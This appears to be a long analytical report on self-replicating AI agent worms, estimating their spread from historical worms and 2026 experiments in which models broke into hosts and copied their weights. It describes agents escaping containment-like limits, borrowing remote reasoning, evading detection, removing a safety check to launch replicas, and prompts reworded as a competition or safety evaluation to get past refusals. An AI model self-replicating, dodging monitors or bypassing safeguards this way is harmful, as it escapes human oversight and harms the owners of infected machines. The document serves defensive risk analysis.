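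Shai-Hulud spread when people or automated build systems installed an infected package, rather than by scanning for hosts. The number of attempts per day, c, was therefore the number of these installations per day, and s was the share that took place on a computer with a usable publishing token. If programmers install a package 1,000 times a day, and one installation in 500 happens on such a computer, the package yields two new infected publishers a day. A package with a hundred times as many users yields 200. Popular packages act as hubs, so Shai-Hulud's spread depended heavily on whether it infected the publisher of one.

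A laptop that held a token was equally susceptible whether or not its operating system was fully patched, so npm and its users had to revoke tokens or make them expire sooner to reduce s.

AI agents could also look for credentials, and an agent that reads files and messages may find some that a fixed search would miss. Programmers' computers are more likely than cameras to have enough memory to run a model, and some stolen credentials give access to cloud accounts where an agent could start a machine with a GPU. Shai-Hulud carried no model, so its record shows that this supply of hosts exists but not how many of them could run one.

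### The monoculture debate

If most computers run the same software, a single flaw makes most of them susceptible. Dan Geer and six other security specialists made this argument against Microsoft's dominance in the 2003 paper *CyberInsecurity*, and compared a network of identical systems to a field planted with one crop. Suppose a worm carries one exploit (code that uses a particular flaw) and has an R of 5 when every target runs the same product. If the targets were split evenly among five products, s would fall to a fifth of its value and R would fall to 1. With ten products, R would be 0.5.

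Witty complicates this argument because it spread through a firewall product with a very small market share. *The Witty Worm was special* concludes that worms are viable "even in niches without a software monopoly", and David Moore made the same point in SDSC's release. But Witty could infect only hosts that ran that firewall. A worm that sends thousands of packets a second may be above the threshold in a population of 12,000, but the diversity of software on other machines still limits how far it spreads.

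Ken Birman and Fred Schneider raised a different objection in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009). Many break-ins exploit mistakes in how people set up their systems, and an organisation makes fewer of these mistakes with only one system to understand. They recommended keeping the common product and varying it automatically, for example by arranging each copy's memory differently, so that an exploit that works on one copy fails on others. An organisation with five operating systems also gives an intruder five sets of flaws to choose from, and the intruder may need only one flaw to get in.

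Machines that seem diverse can also share a weakness. Mirai infected devices from many manufacturers that all shipped them with known passwords, and the hosts Shai-Hulud infected shared a software library.

Geer and colleagues were right about damage but only partly right about the threshold. AI weakens the case for diversity in another way. Diversity protects people because exploits are scarce. A worm with exploits for three of ten equally common products can break into three tenths of the targets, and one with exploits for all ten can break into every target. If agents could easily devise a new attack for each well-maintained machine, as the Toronto worm does for its easier targets, a varied population would be little safer than a uniform one.

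### Why large worms became rare

Halstead and Righetti, of the research institute GovAI, say large worms became rare mainly because exploits are scarce. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected from thousands to tens of millions of systems. Better security has since made this much harder, and states carried out the recent major attacks. In 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya both relied on exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked that April.

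Halstead and Righetti use the term "elite exploit" for an exploit that needs no action by the victim, lets the attacker run code remotely with at least administrator privileges, and works on more than 10 million systems. They judge that developing one is much harder than any other part of building a destructive worm, often by a factor of ten or more.

The bottleneck Halstead and Righetti describe applies to worms that cause billions of dollars of damage. A worm can exceed the threshold without an elite exploit, since Witty infected about 12,000 machines and Mirai about 600,000. Halstead and Righetti also leave out worms that rewrite their own attacks after release. An agent that can do this might infect many small groups of vulnerable machines, using a different exploit for each, and so reach a large total.

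To estimate the risk, they ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. They invited 33 people and paid participants an average of about $700. Thirteen "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, and eight cybersecurity experts answered in July and August 2025. Thirteen superforecasters and four experts answered a second wave that winter. Respondents compared a world without further AI progress to one in which AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months of full-time work. Halstead and Righetti put the number of such hackers at 10,000 to 100,000, so a quarter would be 2,500 to 25,000.

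In the second scenario, the median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. In a separate calculation, which multiplied attackers' capability, their willingness and the likely damage, the estimated increase from the first major attack alone was $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

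These figures are rough. Halstead and Righetti chose experts who were easy to reach, and with only four experts in a wave, one changed answer can move the median substantially. Respondents had also read a shortened draft of the report, which left out the authors' probabilities but kept their framing of the problem. Finally, respondents estimated damage, which depends on how many people launch worms as well as on how far each worm spreads, so their answers don't give a value of s.

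The median expert expected AI to reach the level in the scenario in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti write that both forecasts "now appear conservative". When they ran the survey, AI models were good at finding flaws but poor at turning them into exploits. Anthropic's Claude Mythos was later much better at writing exploits. Halstead and Righetti did not think AI had yet reached the level in the scenario, because Mythos was not publicly available without strong safeguards.

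Respondents also considered giving defenders access to a new model four months before its weights became public. The median respondent in each group expected this to reduce the risk. The head start would lower s by letting defenders find and fix flaws first, but several respondents doubted that four months would be long enough.

### Which machines can run a model

The second share in s depends on hardware. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman tested how little hardware would do. They bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes at about $55 each and connected them, as Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, recounts. Together the boxes ran a model with 26 billion parameters at 0.39 tokens a second. (A token is a word or a piece of one.)

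Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory, too little for the whole model, so the researchers compressed the model and split its layers among the boxes. The boxes work one at a time, each passing its result to the next while the others wait. 差评's *要什么英伟达，你家的电视盒子也能跑大模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the study, attributes much of the slowness to this waiting. At 0.39 tokens a second, the boxes together produce about 34,000 tokens a day, enough for fewer than two attacks if each took 20,000 tokens.

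A second test measured how well a model could set up another model on unfamiliar hardware. Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, had to get another small model, Llama3.1-8B, running on nine types of machine, and it succeeded on eight. Another Chinese account, 爱范儿's *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), reports that the types ranged from a small Jetson Nano board to a Mac and a computer with an RTX 4090, a powerful graphics card. The test counted each type once, however many people own it, so the result does not show what share of the world's devices could run a model.

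The same small model did better when Zhou and Freeman gave each new instance the code, files and short notes that the previous one had left. Over six generations, the success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%. In a spreading agent, an inherited improvement of this kind could raise R from below 1 to above 1.

The third test came closest to a worm. A larger model, GLM-5.2, had to spread from device to device on a closed network of eight emulated Android devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials, and 差评 gives the total as 39 successes and one failure. The devices had an open debugging port that required no password, so the agent hardly had to break in, and Zhou and Freeman treat the result as an upper bound. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes that the tests were simplified and left out some security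 steps.

GLM-5.2, which is too large for such devices, installed Llama3.1-8B instead of itself. Models of up to 30 billion parameters still make mistakes when they have to carry out the whole chain, so the installed copies probably could not spread further. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) lists five models with separate roles in the study. No model both fit on the devices and did the spreading.

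Saxton's experiment shows how large the gap can be on a single device. He put a model with 1 billion parameters on a 4-gigabyte board that already controlled the lights in his house. It generated about 13 tokens a second, faster than he could read, and passed six of eight simple checks. But when he asked it to turn on a garage light that was not on its list of permitted devices, it issued the command anyway. A version with 4 billion parameters needed about 3.6 gigabytes, but the board had only 3 free.

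Whether a host can run a replica depends on the smallest model that can do the whole job. If next year's 9-billion-parameter model can do what only GLM-5.2 can do now, millions of devices will become susceptible without any change to the devices themselves. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate, which 爱范儿 gives as 13.7 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That forecast is about performance on the simplified tests, so a small model that meets it may still fail against a device with a closed port.

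### From reachable machines to replicas

Several counts of vulnerable hardware exist, but they measure slightly different things. Google said in a lawsuit in July 2025 that a botnet called BadBox 2.0 had compromised more than 10 million Android devices. Many of them were infected before their owners bought them, so the figure does not show how many an outsider could break into. Kimwolf, a botnet that took over Android TV boxes remotely, peaked at over 2 million devices, according to 爱范儿. Many of these were behind home routers, and Kimwolf reached them through services that rent out household internet connections, so a scan of public addresses would have missed them.

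At 15 boxes per replica, Kimwolf's devices could have held about 133,000 replicas. But 爱范儿 estimates that the devices' combined computing power equals that of only about 40 H100 GPUs, which are common in data centres.

In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 servers exposed to the internet that were running Ollama, a program for running open-weight models. These servers can already run some model, but many have no large GPU. Anyone can send prompts to them, but that does not mean anyone can install software on them.

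The table estimates the number of replicas for each population. The first row uses the counts above, the number of boxes per replica comes from Zhou and Freeman's demonstration, and the remaining shares are illustrative assumptions.

| Step | Android TV boxes | Open model servers |
|---|---|---|
| Known population | 2,000,000 | 175,000 |
| Agent can break in and take control | 1 in 4 (assumed): 500,000 | 1 in 20 (assumed): 8,750 |
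| Enough memory for the model | 1 in 2 (assumed): 250,000 | 1 in 10 (assumed): 875 |
| Machines per replica | 15: about 17,000 replicas | 1 (assumed): 875 replicas |

The bottom row is the maximum number of replicas that could run at once. R depends on the shares. For the servers, s is 1/20 × 1/10, or 0.005. With the other values from the worked example (five attempts a day, a one-in-five chance of success and 30 days of activity), R is 0.15. It would be 1.35 if both assumed shares were three times as high, and about 0.02 if both were a third as high. No published measurements are good enough to rule out either case, so R could be above or below 1 even for an agent whose skills are known.

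Although s is much higher for the boxes, at 1/8, the agent has to capture 15 of them to make one replica. With the same success rate, it needs 600 attempts per replica, compared with 1,000 for the servers. It also has to keep the group together. If each box stays available for 30 days on average, a group of 15 loses its first member after about two days, and the model stops unless a spare takes over. A smaller model would need fewer boxes, so each replica would take fewer attempts and lose members less often.

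The shares multiply correctly only if each one describes the machines left after the previous step. Owners probably guard expensive GPU servers better than old office computers. If so, multiplying the share of all computers that are exploitable by the share of all computers that have a large GPU would overestimate s.

### Borrowed reasoning

A host too weak to run a model can still help a worm spread by sending its prompts to a stronger host, as in the Toronto worm. The weak host runs only the harness and can attack other machines from its own position on the network.

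Suppose that each active host, weak or strong, infects an average of 0.1 new GPU hosts before it is removed. GPU hosts alone would then have an R of 0.1 and die out quickly. If weak hosts are easy to find and each GPU host supports nine of them, the group of ten infects one new GPU host on average, which is exactly the threshold for sustained spread. With 19 weak hosts per GPU host, the group infects two. Weak hosts can therefore make up for a shortage of GPU hosts, but if the agent never captures a second GPU host, it can grow only until the first is fully occupied.

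The number of weak hosts a GPU can support depends on what limits the agent's speed. An agent may spend most of its time waiting for scans and downloads. If a GPU can do the reasoning for 50 attempts a day and each host can make only five, the GPU can support ten hosts, including the machine it is in. An eleventh host adds no attempts, because the GPU is already at its limit. If reasoning takes most of the time, as it would on the TV boxes, weak hosts add almost no attempts. They may still raise s by giving the agent access to places it could not reach before, such as a company's internal network.

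The arrangement also makes the weak hosts easier to stop. A weak host stops when either it or its GPU host is lost. If the weak host would last 30 days on average by itself and the GPU host lasts ten, the weak host stays active for an average of 7.5 days, assuming both lifetimes are exponential. Removing one GPU host can also stop ten weak hosts at once. The agent can reduce this risk by letting weak hosts switch to another GPU, but they then need a way to find one. Internet providers can also notice the constant traffic between machines, according to 爱范儿's report on Anthropic's study.

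Hosts too weak to run a model could instead send prompts to the open model servers that SentinelOne and Censys counted, without breaking into them. The agent would then need no GPU hosts of its own, but it would depend on other people leaving their servers open and on those servers having a model good enough for the task.

Zhou and Freeman found that it matters which model is in charge. Small models did no better when they could ask stronger ones for help, and 爱范儿 reports that they often did not know what to ask. A weak host that only carries out a strong model's instructions avoids this problem because the strong model decides what to do, but the host can do nothing once it loses its connection to that model.

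## How often an attempt yields a copy that can copy itself

In the worked example, q, the chance that an attempt on a susceptible host produces a copy that can copy itself, was one in five. A laboratory can measure q more easily than the other factors because it needs only an agent, a target and a count of successes. Two studies from May and June 2026 report such counts, although neither measured q exactly as the formula for R defines it.

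### Running copies and fertile copies

An attempt on a susceptible host can fail in three ways. The agent may not get in, it may get in but fail to start a copy, or it may start a sterile copy, which runs but cannot make another. Suppose an agent breaks into 60% of the susceptible machines it attacks and gets a copy running on half of those, and two thirds of the running copies can copy themselves. Then q is 0.6 × 0.5 × 2/3, or 0.2. A test that ends when the copy answers a question would give 0.3, and anyone who used that number for q would overestimate R by half.

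The copies in Anthropic's trials on emulated devices probably could not copy themselves, because a strong model had installed a much weaker one. The only proof that a copy can copy itself is a further copy, so an experiment has to follow at least two generations to observe q directly.

### The Palisade experiments

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research ran more than 1,000 trials. In most of them, an agent in one isolated environment on a GPU server attacked a website in another. The researchers built four websites, each with a different common type of flaw: a login that an intruder could forge, two kinds of injection (in which a site treats a visitor's text as commands), and a missing check on who is an administrator. Each site also held login details for the machine it ran on, which real sites rarely do. The flaws were easy to exploit and undefended. The researchers instructed the agent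 to copy itself to a named target, but it had to find the flaw itself.

The table gives results for the first website. A trial counted as a success if the copied model answered a request, whether or not it could copy itself again. The rates that Air and colleagues emphasise exclude trials in which the model refused the task.

| Agent | Took control of the target | Copy running, refusals excluded | Copy running, all trials |
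|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 of 36 | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (73%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 34 of 36 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 of 48 | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 30 of 47 | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 25 of 31 | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |

The three Qwen models, which are open-weight, copied themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 run on their developers' servers and have no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead.

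The closed models rarely failed because they couldn't break in. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, two earlier OpenAI models, took control of the target in 122 of the 132 trials they did not refuse, but never got a copy running. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, took control in all 36 of its trials and got a copy running in two. On a test of hacking alone, Opus 4 would have scored the same as Opus 4.6, which came out nine months later and got a copy running in 29 of 36 trials.

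The Qwen results depend heavily on the harness. One agent broke in and then had to start a second agent to do the copying, so each began with an empty memory. Qwen3.5-122B gained control in 30 trials but started the second agent in only half of them. Air and colleagues write that later failures usually came from a transfer timing out or an agent running out of room for text, rather than from a lack of ability. They did not tune the harness for any model, and a better one might raise q considerably without any change to the weights.

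The samples are also small. Nine successes in 47 trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 10% and 33%.

### How many susceptible targets a replica needs

A replica makes c × D attempts in its lifetime, and a share s of them fall on susceptible hosts. If m stands for c × s × D, the number of attempts on susceptible hosts, then R = m × q. The threshold R = 1 is therefore at

m = 1/q

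This break-even number of susceptible targets is about 1.2 at Opus 4.6's success rate, 3 at Qwen3.6-27B's and 5.2 at Qwen3.5-122B's. At a success rate of 6%, it is about 17.

The replica in the worked example reached three susceptible hosts before it was removed. If we generously assume that every running copy can copy itself, the rates in the table would give the replica an R of 2.4 for Opus 4.6, 1.0 for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.57 for Qwen3.5-122B.

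The Opus 4.6 agent made copies of Qwen3.5-122B, not of Opus. If it reached three susceptible hosts, it would produce an average of 2.4 Qwen replicas, and each of those would produce only 0.57 more. The outbreak would fade after about six copies in all. A more capable first agent makes the outbreak start larger, but whether it continues depends on the q of the model that gets copied. The 81% would apply to every generation only if an open-weight model reached it. Air and colleagues included the closed models to estimate how high the rate for open-weight models might rise.

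### Refusals

Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of its 124 trials. Counting those refusals as failures lowers its success rate from 19% to 7% and raises its break-even number from 5.2 to about 14. When refusals are counted the same way for the other models, GPT-5.4's break-even number rises from 3 to about 7, and Opus 4.6's barely changes.

Which rate to use depends on who launches the agent. Someone who deliberately releases an open-weight model can train it not to refuse, or reword the prompt until it complies. Air and colleagues found that models often accepted the task when the prompt described it as a hacking competition or a safety evaluation. For such an attacker, the rate that excludes refusals is the better guide. The rate over all trials applies to an unmodified model given the study's own mixture of prompts, so it better reflects how well refusals protect against a careless or unskilled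 user.

Refusals also differ from other failures because replicas inherit their prompt. If the first agent accepts the wording, its successors probably will too, but if it refuses, the outbreak ends on the first host. Refusals can also depend on the target. Qwen3.5-122B refused none of 114 trials against the second website but 327 of 421 in the next round, an increase that Air and colleagues attribute to a target's name in the prompt. A lineage could therefore spread for several generations and then stop at a host whose name resembles a real company's.

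### Later generations

To test whether copies could copy themselves, Air and colleagues saved the state of a machine on which Qwen3.5-122B had installed itself and used that machine as the attacker in a second round. Second-round attackers got another copy running in 10 of 114 trials (9%). In a third round, copies made in the second round did so in 6 of 94 trials (6%), or 6 of 421 if refusals are counted.

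The success rate fell from 19% to 9% to 6% over the three rounds, but each round had different websites as targets, so the decline is not a clean measure of quality lost from one copy to the next. Harder break-ins cannot be the cause, because attackers took control of the target in 64% of trials in the first round, 94% in the second and 96% in the third. The extra failures came during the copying. In the first round, all nine trials that transferred the weights ended with a working copy, but only 10 of 22 did in the second round and 6 of 16 in the third.

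This may be because the copies inherited awkward settings that earlier agents had improvised, because the target machines differed, or because many trials shared a poor saved state. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by using the same target in every round and saved states from many different parents.

In most of these trials, the researchers' software started the agent on the newly infected machine. Air and colleagues came closest to measuring q in a variant where the parent also had to launch its copy against the next target. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 2 of 32 trials and Qwen3.6-35B in 1 of 16, both about 6%. For the larger model, that is a third of its ordinary first-round rate of 19%, though Air and colleagues describe the rates as close. With only two successes in 32 trials, the larger model's true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 20%, so the break-even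 number could be between 5 and almost 60.

One demonstration used no saved states. The researchers rented four machines with GPUs in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the first. The agent broke into the second machine, copied its weights, harness and prompt there, and launched the copy. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the copy there did the same to the fourth. The websites they attacked each had a different flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help, and the researchers stopped it while the last copy was still able to attack.

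The chain shows that a copy can copy itself, but a single completed run is not enough to estimate how often this happens. If each step succeeded a third of the time, three successes in a row would occur about once in 27 tries. The researchers also set exactly one target address for each machine in advance, so no copy could have had more than one successor.

### The Toronto worm

Guan and colleagues gave their worm much more time and a choice of targets. In each of 15 runs, they released one agent into a simulated company network of 33 hosts and left it alone for seven days. The hosts included Linux and Windows machines and small connected devices, and the researchers had given each at least one security flaw.

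In an average run, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, took full control of 23.1 of the 33 hosts (70%) and started replicas on 20.4 (62%). (The paper reports the exploited share of the network as 73.8%, but it divides 23.1 by the 31.3 vulnerabilities identified instead of the 33 hosts.) Runs reached 5.1 generations on average and seven at most, so copies made further copies. The researchers confirmed the infections by inspecting the hosts directly, because the agents sometimes rewrote their own code and could have corrupted their logs.

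Once the worm controlled a host, it started a replica there 88% of the time, far more often than the Qwen agents did in the Palisade trials. The Toronto harness had ready-made tools for packing up the worm and launching it, and the model stepped in mainly when those failed. In early tests, for example, a safety check misread some operating systems and shut new replicas down as they started. On several occasions the parent read the error message, removed the check and launched a replica that worked. (The outer containment, which the agents could not reach, held throughout.)

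Success per attempt was much lower than success per host. The host-by-host results add up to 337 successful break-ins from 996 attempts, or 34%. Guan and colleagues report 44% for the exploitation stage. The two figures are roughly consistent if the 44% covers only attempts that had already found the right flaw, which were 82% of the total. If 88% of the break-ins led to a replica, q was about 30%, and a replica had to make between three and four attempts on susceptible hosts, on average, to replace itself.

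This estimate applies to replicas that use a model running on another machine. To save hardware, Guan and colleagues ran the model for all 15 experiments on a shared pool of 30 GPUs outside the simulated networks. Each replica sent its queries to its parent, and they passed back through earlier generations to the first machine, which sent them to the pool. Replicas on the five hosts designated as GPU machines therefore did not have to set up a model. In a separate test, the agent started with full control of such hosts. It installed the model and launched a replica that used it in 22 of 32 attempts (69%), compared with 30 of 32 (94%) when the replica used a model running elsewhere. At the lower rate, q would be about 23%.

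Guan and colleagues argue that the shared pool may have made the spread look faster but did not inflate the number of infections, because a worm that fails to install a model can fall back on one it already has. The argument holds as long as an earlier model is still running. No single experiment showed the worm both spreading for days and running entirely on GPUs it had captured.

Three hosts had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm exploited all three, succeeding in 41 of 67 attempts. The harness gave the model published advisories, some with instructions for exploiting the flaw, and the model turned them into working attacks. The set of susceptible hosts can therefore grow after release as new flaws are published, so patching has to cover those flaws too.

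The hosts had minimal defenses. They kept ordinary logs but had no antivirus, endpoint detection (software that monitors a computer for signs of intrusion), or active firewall, and every machine could reach every other. The researchers also supplied starting login details on two hosts. Nobody removed replicas during the main runs, so the results contain no information about D.

### Repeated attempts

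The worm reached most of the network, although most of its attempts failed, because replicas kept returning to hosts that had resisted earlier ones. If every attempt on a host succeeds with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)^n

At a q of 19%, five attempts give a 65% chance of success and ten give 88%. At 6%, ten attempts give only 46%.

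Each success takes 1/q attempts on average, even with retries, so an agent with plenty of susceptible targets gains nothing by returning to one where it has failed. Retries matter when targets are scarce, as servers with large GPUs may be. A replica that can find only two susceptible hosts and tries each once has an R of 0.38 at a q of 19%. If it can try each host up to ten times, its R is about 1.8. The break-even number is therefore a number of attempts, which a replica with enough time can make on fewer hosts.

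The formula fails when it uses one average success rate for very different hosts. In the Toronto experiments, the worm succeeded in all 15 attempts on the easiest host but in only 1 of 54 on the hardest, which it attacked three or four times in a typical run. With the overall success rate of 34%, the formula predicts that the worm would succeed against the hardest host in about three quarters of the runs, but it did so in one of the 15. With that host's own rate of about 2%, the formula gives roughly the right answer.

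Using the average success rate can cause a large error. Suppose the success rate is 60% on half of all hosts and 2% on the other half, for an average of 31%. After five attempts on each host, the formula using the average predicts that 84% of hosts will be infected, but only 54% will be, almost all of them in the easy half. A high success rate in the first days of an outbreak may therefore be a poor guide to the success rate on the remaining hosts.

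Attempts on a single host can also depend on one another. Replicas share the same weights, so if one fails to understand a flaw, the others may fail too. Guan and colleagues found that a failed attack sometimes left the target's software unresponsive, so the next attempt failed even if its method was right. Dependence can also help the worm. Some hosts could be accessed only with a password stored on another machine, so attempts on them were almost sure to fail until a replica found the password and shared it.

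In an extreme case, researchers in the Toronto laboratory mistakenly packaged a file of administrator passwords with the worm. An agent found the file and shared its contents, and the worm spread rapidly. After 80 hours the researchers shut down all the agents but missed one, which used the same passwords to spread across the network again. They excluded this run from their results. For a worm whose agents share what they find, an estimate of q made before such a discovery would be far too low.

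### Planted flaws and noisy traffic

Outside experts doubted that either result would hold on real networks. In Live Science's *'You can't patch your way out of it'*, Michael Agee, who teaches information technology at Trinity Washington University, called the Toronto network "a target-rich test environment" and doubted that the worm would work reliably against even minimal defences. Live Science had earlier reported similar doubts about the Palisade study, whose targets were deliberately made vulnerable.

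The two sets of planted flaws distort different factors. Many of the Toronto flaws were real, and eleven came from a US government list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. But every host had a flaw, which is artificial and mainly inflates s. The Palisade websites were also artificially easy to break into, which inflates q. Air and colleagues accept this, but reply that their main contribution is the copying that follows a break-in, and that other research shows hacking skills improving separately. That is reasonable for a study of capability, but an estimate of q must include both the break-in and the copying. If Qwen3.6-27B broke into real susceptible hosts a tenth as often as it broke into the first website, and copied itself equally well afterwards, its q would drop from 33% to about 3%, and it would need 30 susceptible targets instead of three.

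The experts also objected that moving a model of a hundred gigabytes or more across a monitored company network would probably attract attention, and Agee pointed out that the Toronto worm's scanning and repeated attacks would too. Air and colleagues agree that detection is possible in principle, but reply that their agents moved the weights by several methods and configured each copy differently, and that large model files are routine traffic wherever people do machine learning. Their reply is more convincing for a research cluster than for an ordinary office, where such a transfer would be unusual. The objection about large files does not apply to the Toronto replicas on weak hosts, which carry no model.

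Guan and colleagues reply that a future attacker could use the same reasoning to evade detection, which their prototype did not attempt. They also describe their network, where every machine could reach every other, as a worst case, and expect even basic segmentation to limit the spread substantially. Neither team tested an agent against active monitoring, so it is still debatable how much a real worm's noise would limit its spread.

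The detection rate needed to keep R below 1 can be calculated. Suppose each attempt, whatever its outcome, has a chance d of exposing the attacking replica and getting it removed, and that nothing else removes it. The replica then makes 1/d attempts on average, and R is s × q/d. If every target is susceptible, as in the Toronto network, defenders keep R below 1 only if d is greater than q. Against an agent with a q of 30%, they would have to catch more than 30% of attempts. If one target in fifty is susceptible and q is one in five, as in the worked example, catching one attempt in 250 is enough to hold R at 1. An agent that has to search for its targets gives defenders many more chances to notice it than either experiment did.

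## Removal by patching, cleaning and shutdown

The 2026 replication experiments provide no estimate of D, the average number of days a replica stays active. The best evidence on D comes from worms that people have had to clean up.

### What each kind of removal does to R

The owner of a vulnerable computer can patch it before a worm arrives. After an infection, the owner can clean the computer and either patch it or leave the flaw open. If the worm exists only in memory, restarting the computer removes the worm but leaves the flaw open.

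In the worked example with a D of 60 days, R is 1.2. If owners patch a quarter of the susceptible hosts before the agent reaches them, s falls from 0.02 to 0.015 and R falls to 0.9. If owners instead clean and patch infected hosts in half the time, D falls to 30 days and R falls to 0.6.

Cleaning hosts within 30 days without patching them also gives an R of 0.6 at first, since an agent that picks targets at random will rarely pick a recently cleaned host. But cleaning doesn't shrink the supply of susceptible hosts, and an agent may return to a cleaned host on purpose. If it kept a working password and immediately regained half of the hosts it lost, a host's infections would add up to 60 days on average (30 + 15 + 7.5 and so on), and R would return to 1.2.

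### Code Red

Code Red exploited a flaw in Microsoft's web server software that became public on 18 June 2001. Microsoft released a patch on 26 June, and the first version of the worm appeared on 12 July. Every copy tried the same addresses in the same order, so the worm spread slowly. A version without this mistake began to spread at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July. It infected more than 359,000 hosts in under 14 hours, at a peak rate of 2,000 a minute. It stopped spreading at midnight because its author had programmed it to stop on the 20th of every month.

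In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy (2002) used a research network that covered 1/256 of all internet addresses to trace the outbreak. They counted a host as infected if it tried to contact at least two machines that did not exist. Many of the infected hosts were not working web servers. Their numbers rose at about 8 a.m. local time and fell in the afternoon and evening, which suggests they were office computers whose users did not know they were running a web server.

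Code Red existed only in memory, so switching a computer off removed it, but the computer could catch it again when it was switched back on the next morning. In August, up to 143,000 infected hosts were active at once, each trying about 11 addresses a second. At that rate, a clean but unpatched server would receive the worm again after about 45 minutes on average. At the six addresses a second that Sellke and colleagues assumed, it would take 83 minutes. On 19 July, many computers caught the worm while their owners were installing the patch.

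Moore and colleagues also saw two million infected addresses in two weeks of August, far more than the number of infected computers, because many internet providers regularly give their customers new addresses. An infected computer that changes its address looks like one removal and one new infection. Counting addresses therefore makes an outbreak look larger, and D look shorter, than it is.

To measure patching, Moore and colleagues tested 10,000 randomly chosen hosts of the 359,000 each day. In the last week of July, the number of patched hosts rose by about 1.5% a day, although the news media had widely reported that the worm would resume on 1 August. It did, and infected about 275,000 hosts on the first day. The patched share rose quickly only after that, from 32% to 64%. By 14 August, owners had patched 66% of the infected hosts in the United Kingdom and 60% in the United States, but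 only 20% in South Korea and 13% in China.

### The two-factor model

The logistic curve of the SI model fits the first hours of Code Red well. Stuart Staniford and colleagues used it soon after the outbreak and concluded that the worm had infected almost every vulnerable server online by about 19:00 UTC. But the number of infection attempts fell from about 20:00 until midnight, and the SI model cannot reproduce this fall because it assumes that infected hosts stay infected and keep scanning.

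Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, explained the fall with two additional factors. People removed hosts from the outbreak, and the worm's own traffic slowed it down. Their model divides N vulnerable hosts into four groups: S are susceptible, I are infected and active, C had the worm but have since been removed, and P gained protection before the worm reached them. (Zou and colleagues write R and Q for C and P. The letters here avoid confusion with the reproduction number.) The groups change at these rates:

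dS/dt = −β × S × I − μ × S × (I + C)

dI/dt = β × S × I − γ × I

dC/dt = γ × I

dP/dt = μ × S × (I + C)

β = β₀ × (1 − I/N)^η

The term β × S × I is the number of new infections per unit of time, which move hosts from S to I as in the simpler models. The term γ × I is the number of infected hosts removed per unit of time. Hosts stay infected for an average time of D = 1/γ.

The term μ × S × (I + C) represents the patching of hosts that have not yet caught the worm. I + C is the number of hosts that have ever had it, so patching is slow at first and speeds up as more people hear about the outbreak. It slows again when few susceptible hosts remain.

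The last equation represents congestion. As the infected share I/N grows, the infection rate β falls below its starting value β₀, and a larger η makes it fall faster. Setting η, γ and μ to zero reduces the equations to the SI model.

Zou and colleagues set N to one million, β₀ × N to 0.8, γ to 0.05, μ × N to 0.06 and η to 3. With these values, the number of active infections in the model rises, peaks and declines much as the observed number did. In the model, the worm had infected only about 60% of vulnerable servers by 19:00. A forecast based only on the early growth would therefore have overestimated the outbreak.

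These values also imply an initial reproduction number of 0.8/0.05, or 16. Since each infected server initially passed the worm to about 1.8 others an hour, D was about nine hours.

At the peak, when R has fallen to 1, about 28% of the hosts in the model are still susceptible, and congestion has cut the infection rate to about 22% of its original value (16 × 0.28 × 0.22 is about 1). Owners have patched only about 14% of hosts before infection. In the model, congestion therefore slows the spread much more than early patching does.

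Zou and colleagues chose the parameters to match the observed curve, so the good fit shows that the two factors could explain the decline but not how much each contributed. There is independent evidence for both factors. A router manufacturer reported that the scans had caused some routers to run out of memory and restart. Zou and colleagues also read from Moore's graph that more than 150,000 infected hosts had become inactive before midnight.

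Moore and colleagues wrote that only "a few" hosts had been patched, restarted or filtered that day, and that most became inactive in the final hour. Their measure of inactivity may explain part of the difference. They dated a host's removal from its last observed probe, so a host they missed late in the evening would appear to have stopped early. Some hosts probably became inactive because people shut them down before going home. About 44% of the infected hosts were in the United States, where 20:00 UTC was late afternoon on the east coast.

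An R of 16 would explain why a month of warnings did so little. Patching 32% of the susceptible hosts would have lowered it to about 11, and patching 64% to about 6. To bring R down to the threshold of 1, patching alone would have to cover a fraction 1 − 1/R of the susceptible hosts, which is 94% here.

### Owners who patch late or never

Rescorla (2003), in *Security holes... Who cares?*, followed 891 web servers after a serious flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, was announced on 30 July 2002. Fixes were available within hours, and every major open-source supplier had an update ready within two days. Administrators had fixed 23% of the servers after one week and less than a third after two. Patching then almost stopped, with about 60% of the servers still vulnerable.

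On 13 September a worm called Slapper began to exploit the flaw, and a second wave of patching followed. It levelled off with about a third of the servers still vulnerable. Rescorla concluded that administrators fall into three groups of roughly equal size: those who patch when they hear of a flaw, those who wait until someone exploits it, and those who do nothing. Waiting can be reasonable because patches sometimes cause new problems. The first OpenSSL fix, for example, let attackers crash the server, and most administrators who had installed it did not install the corrected version.

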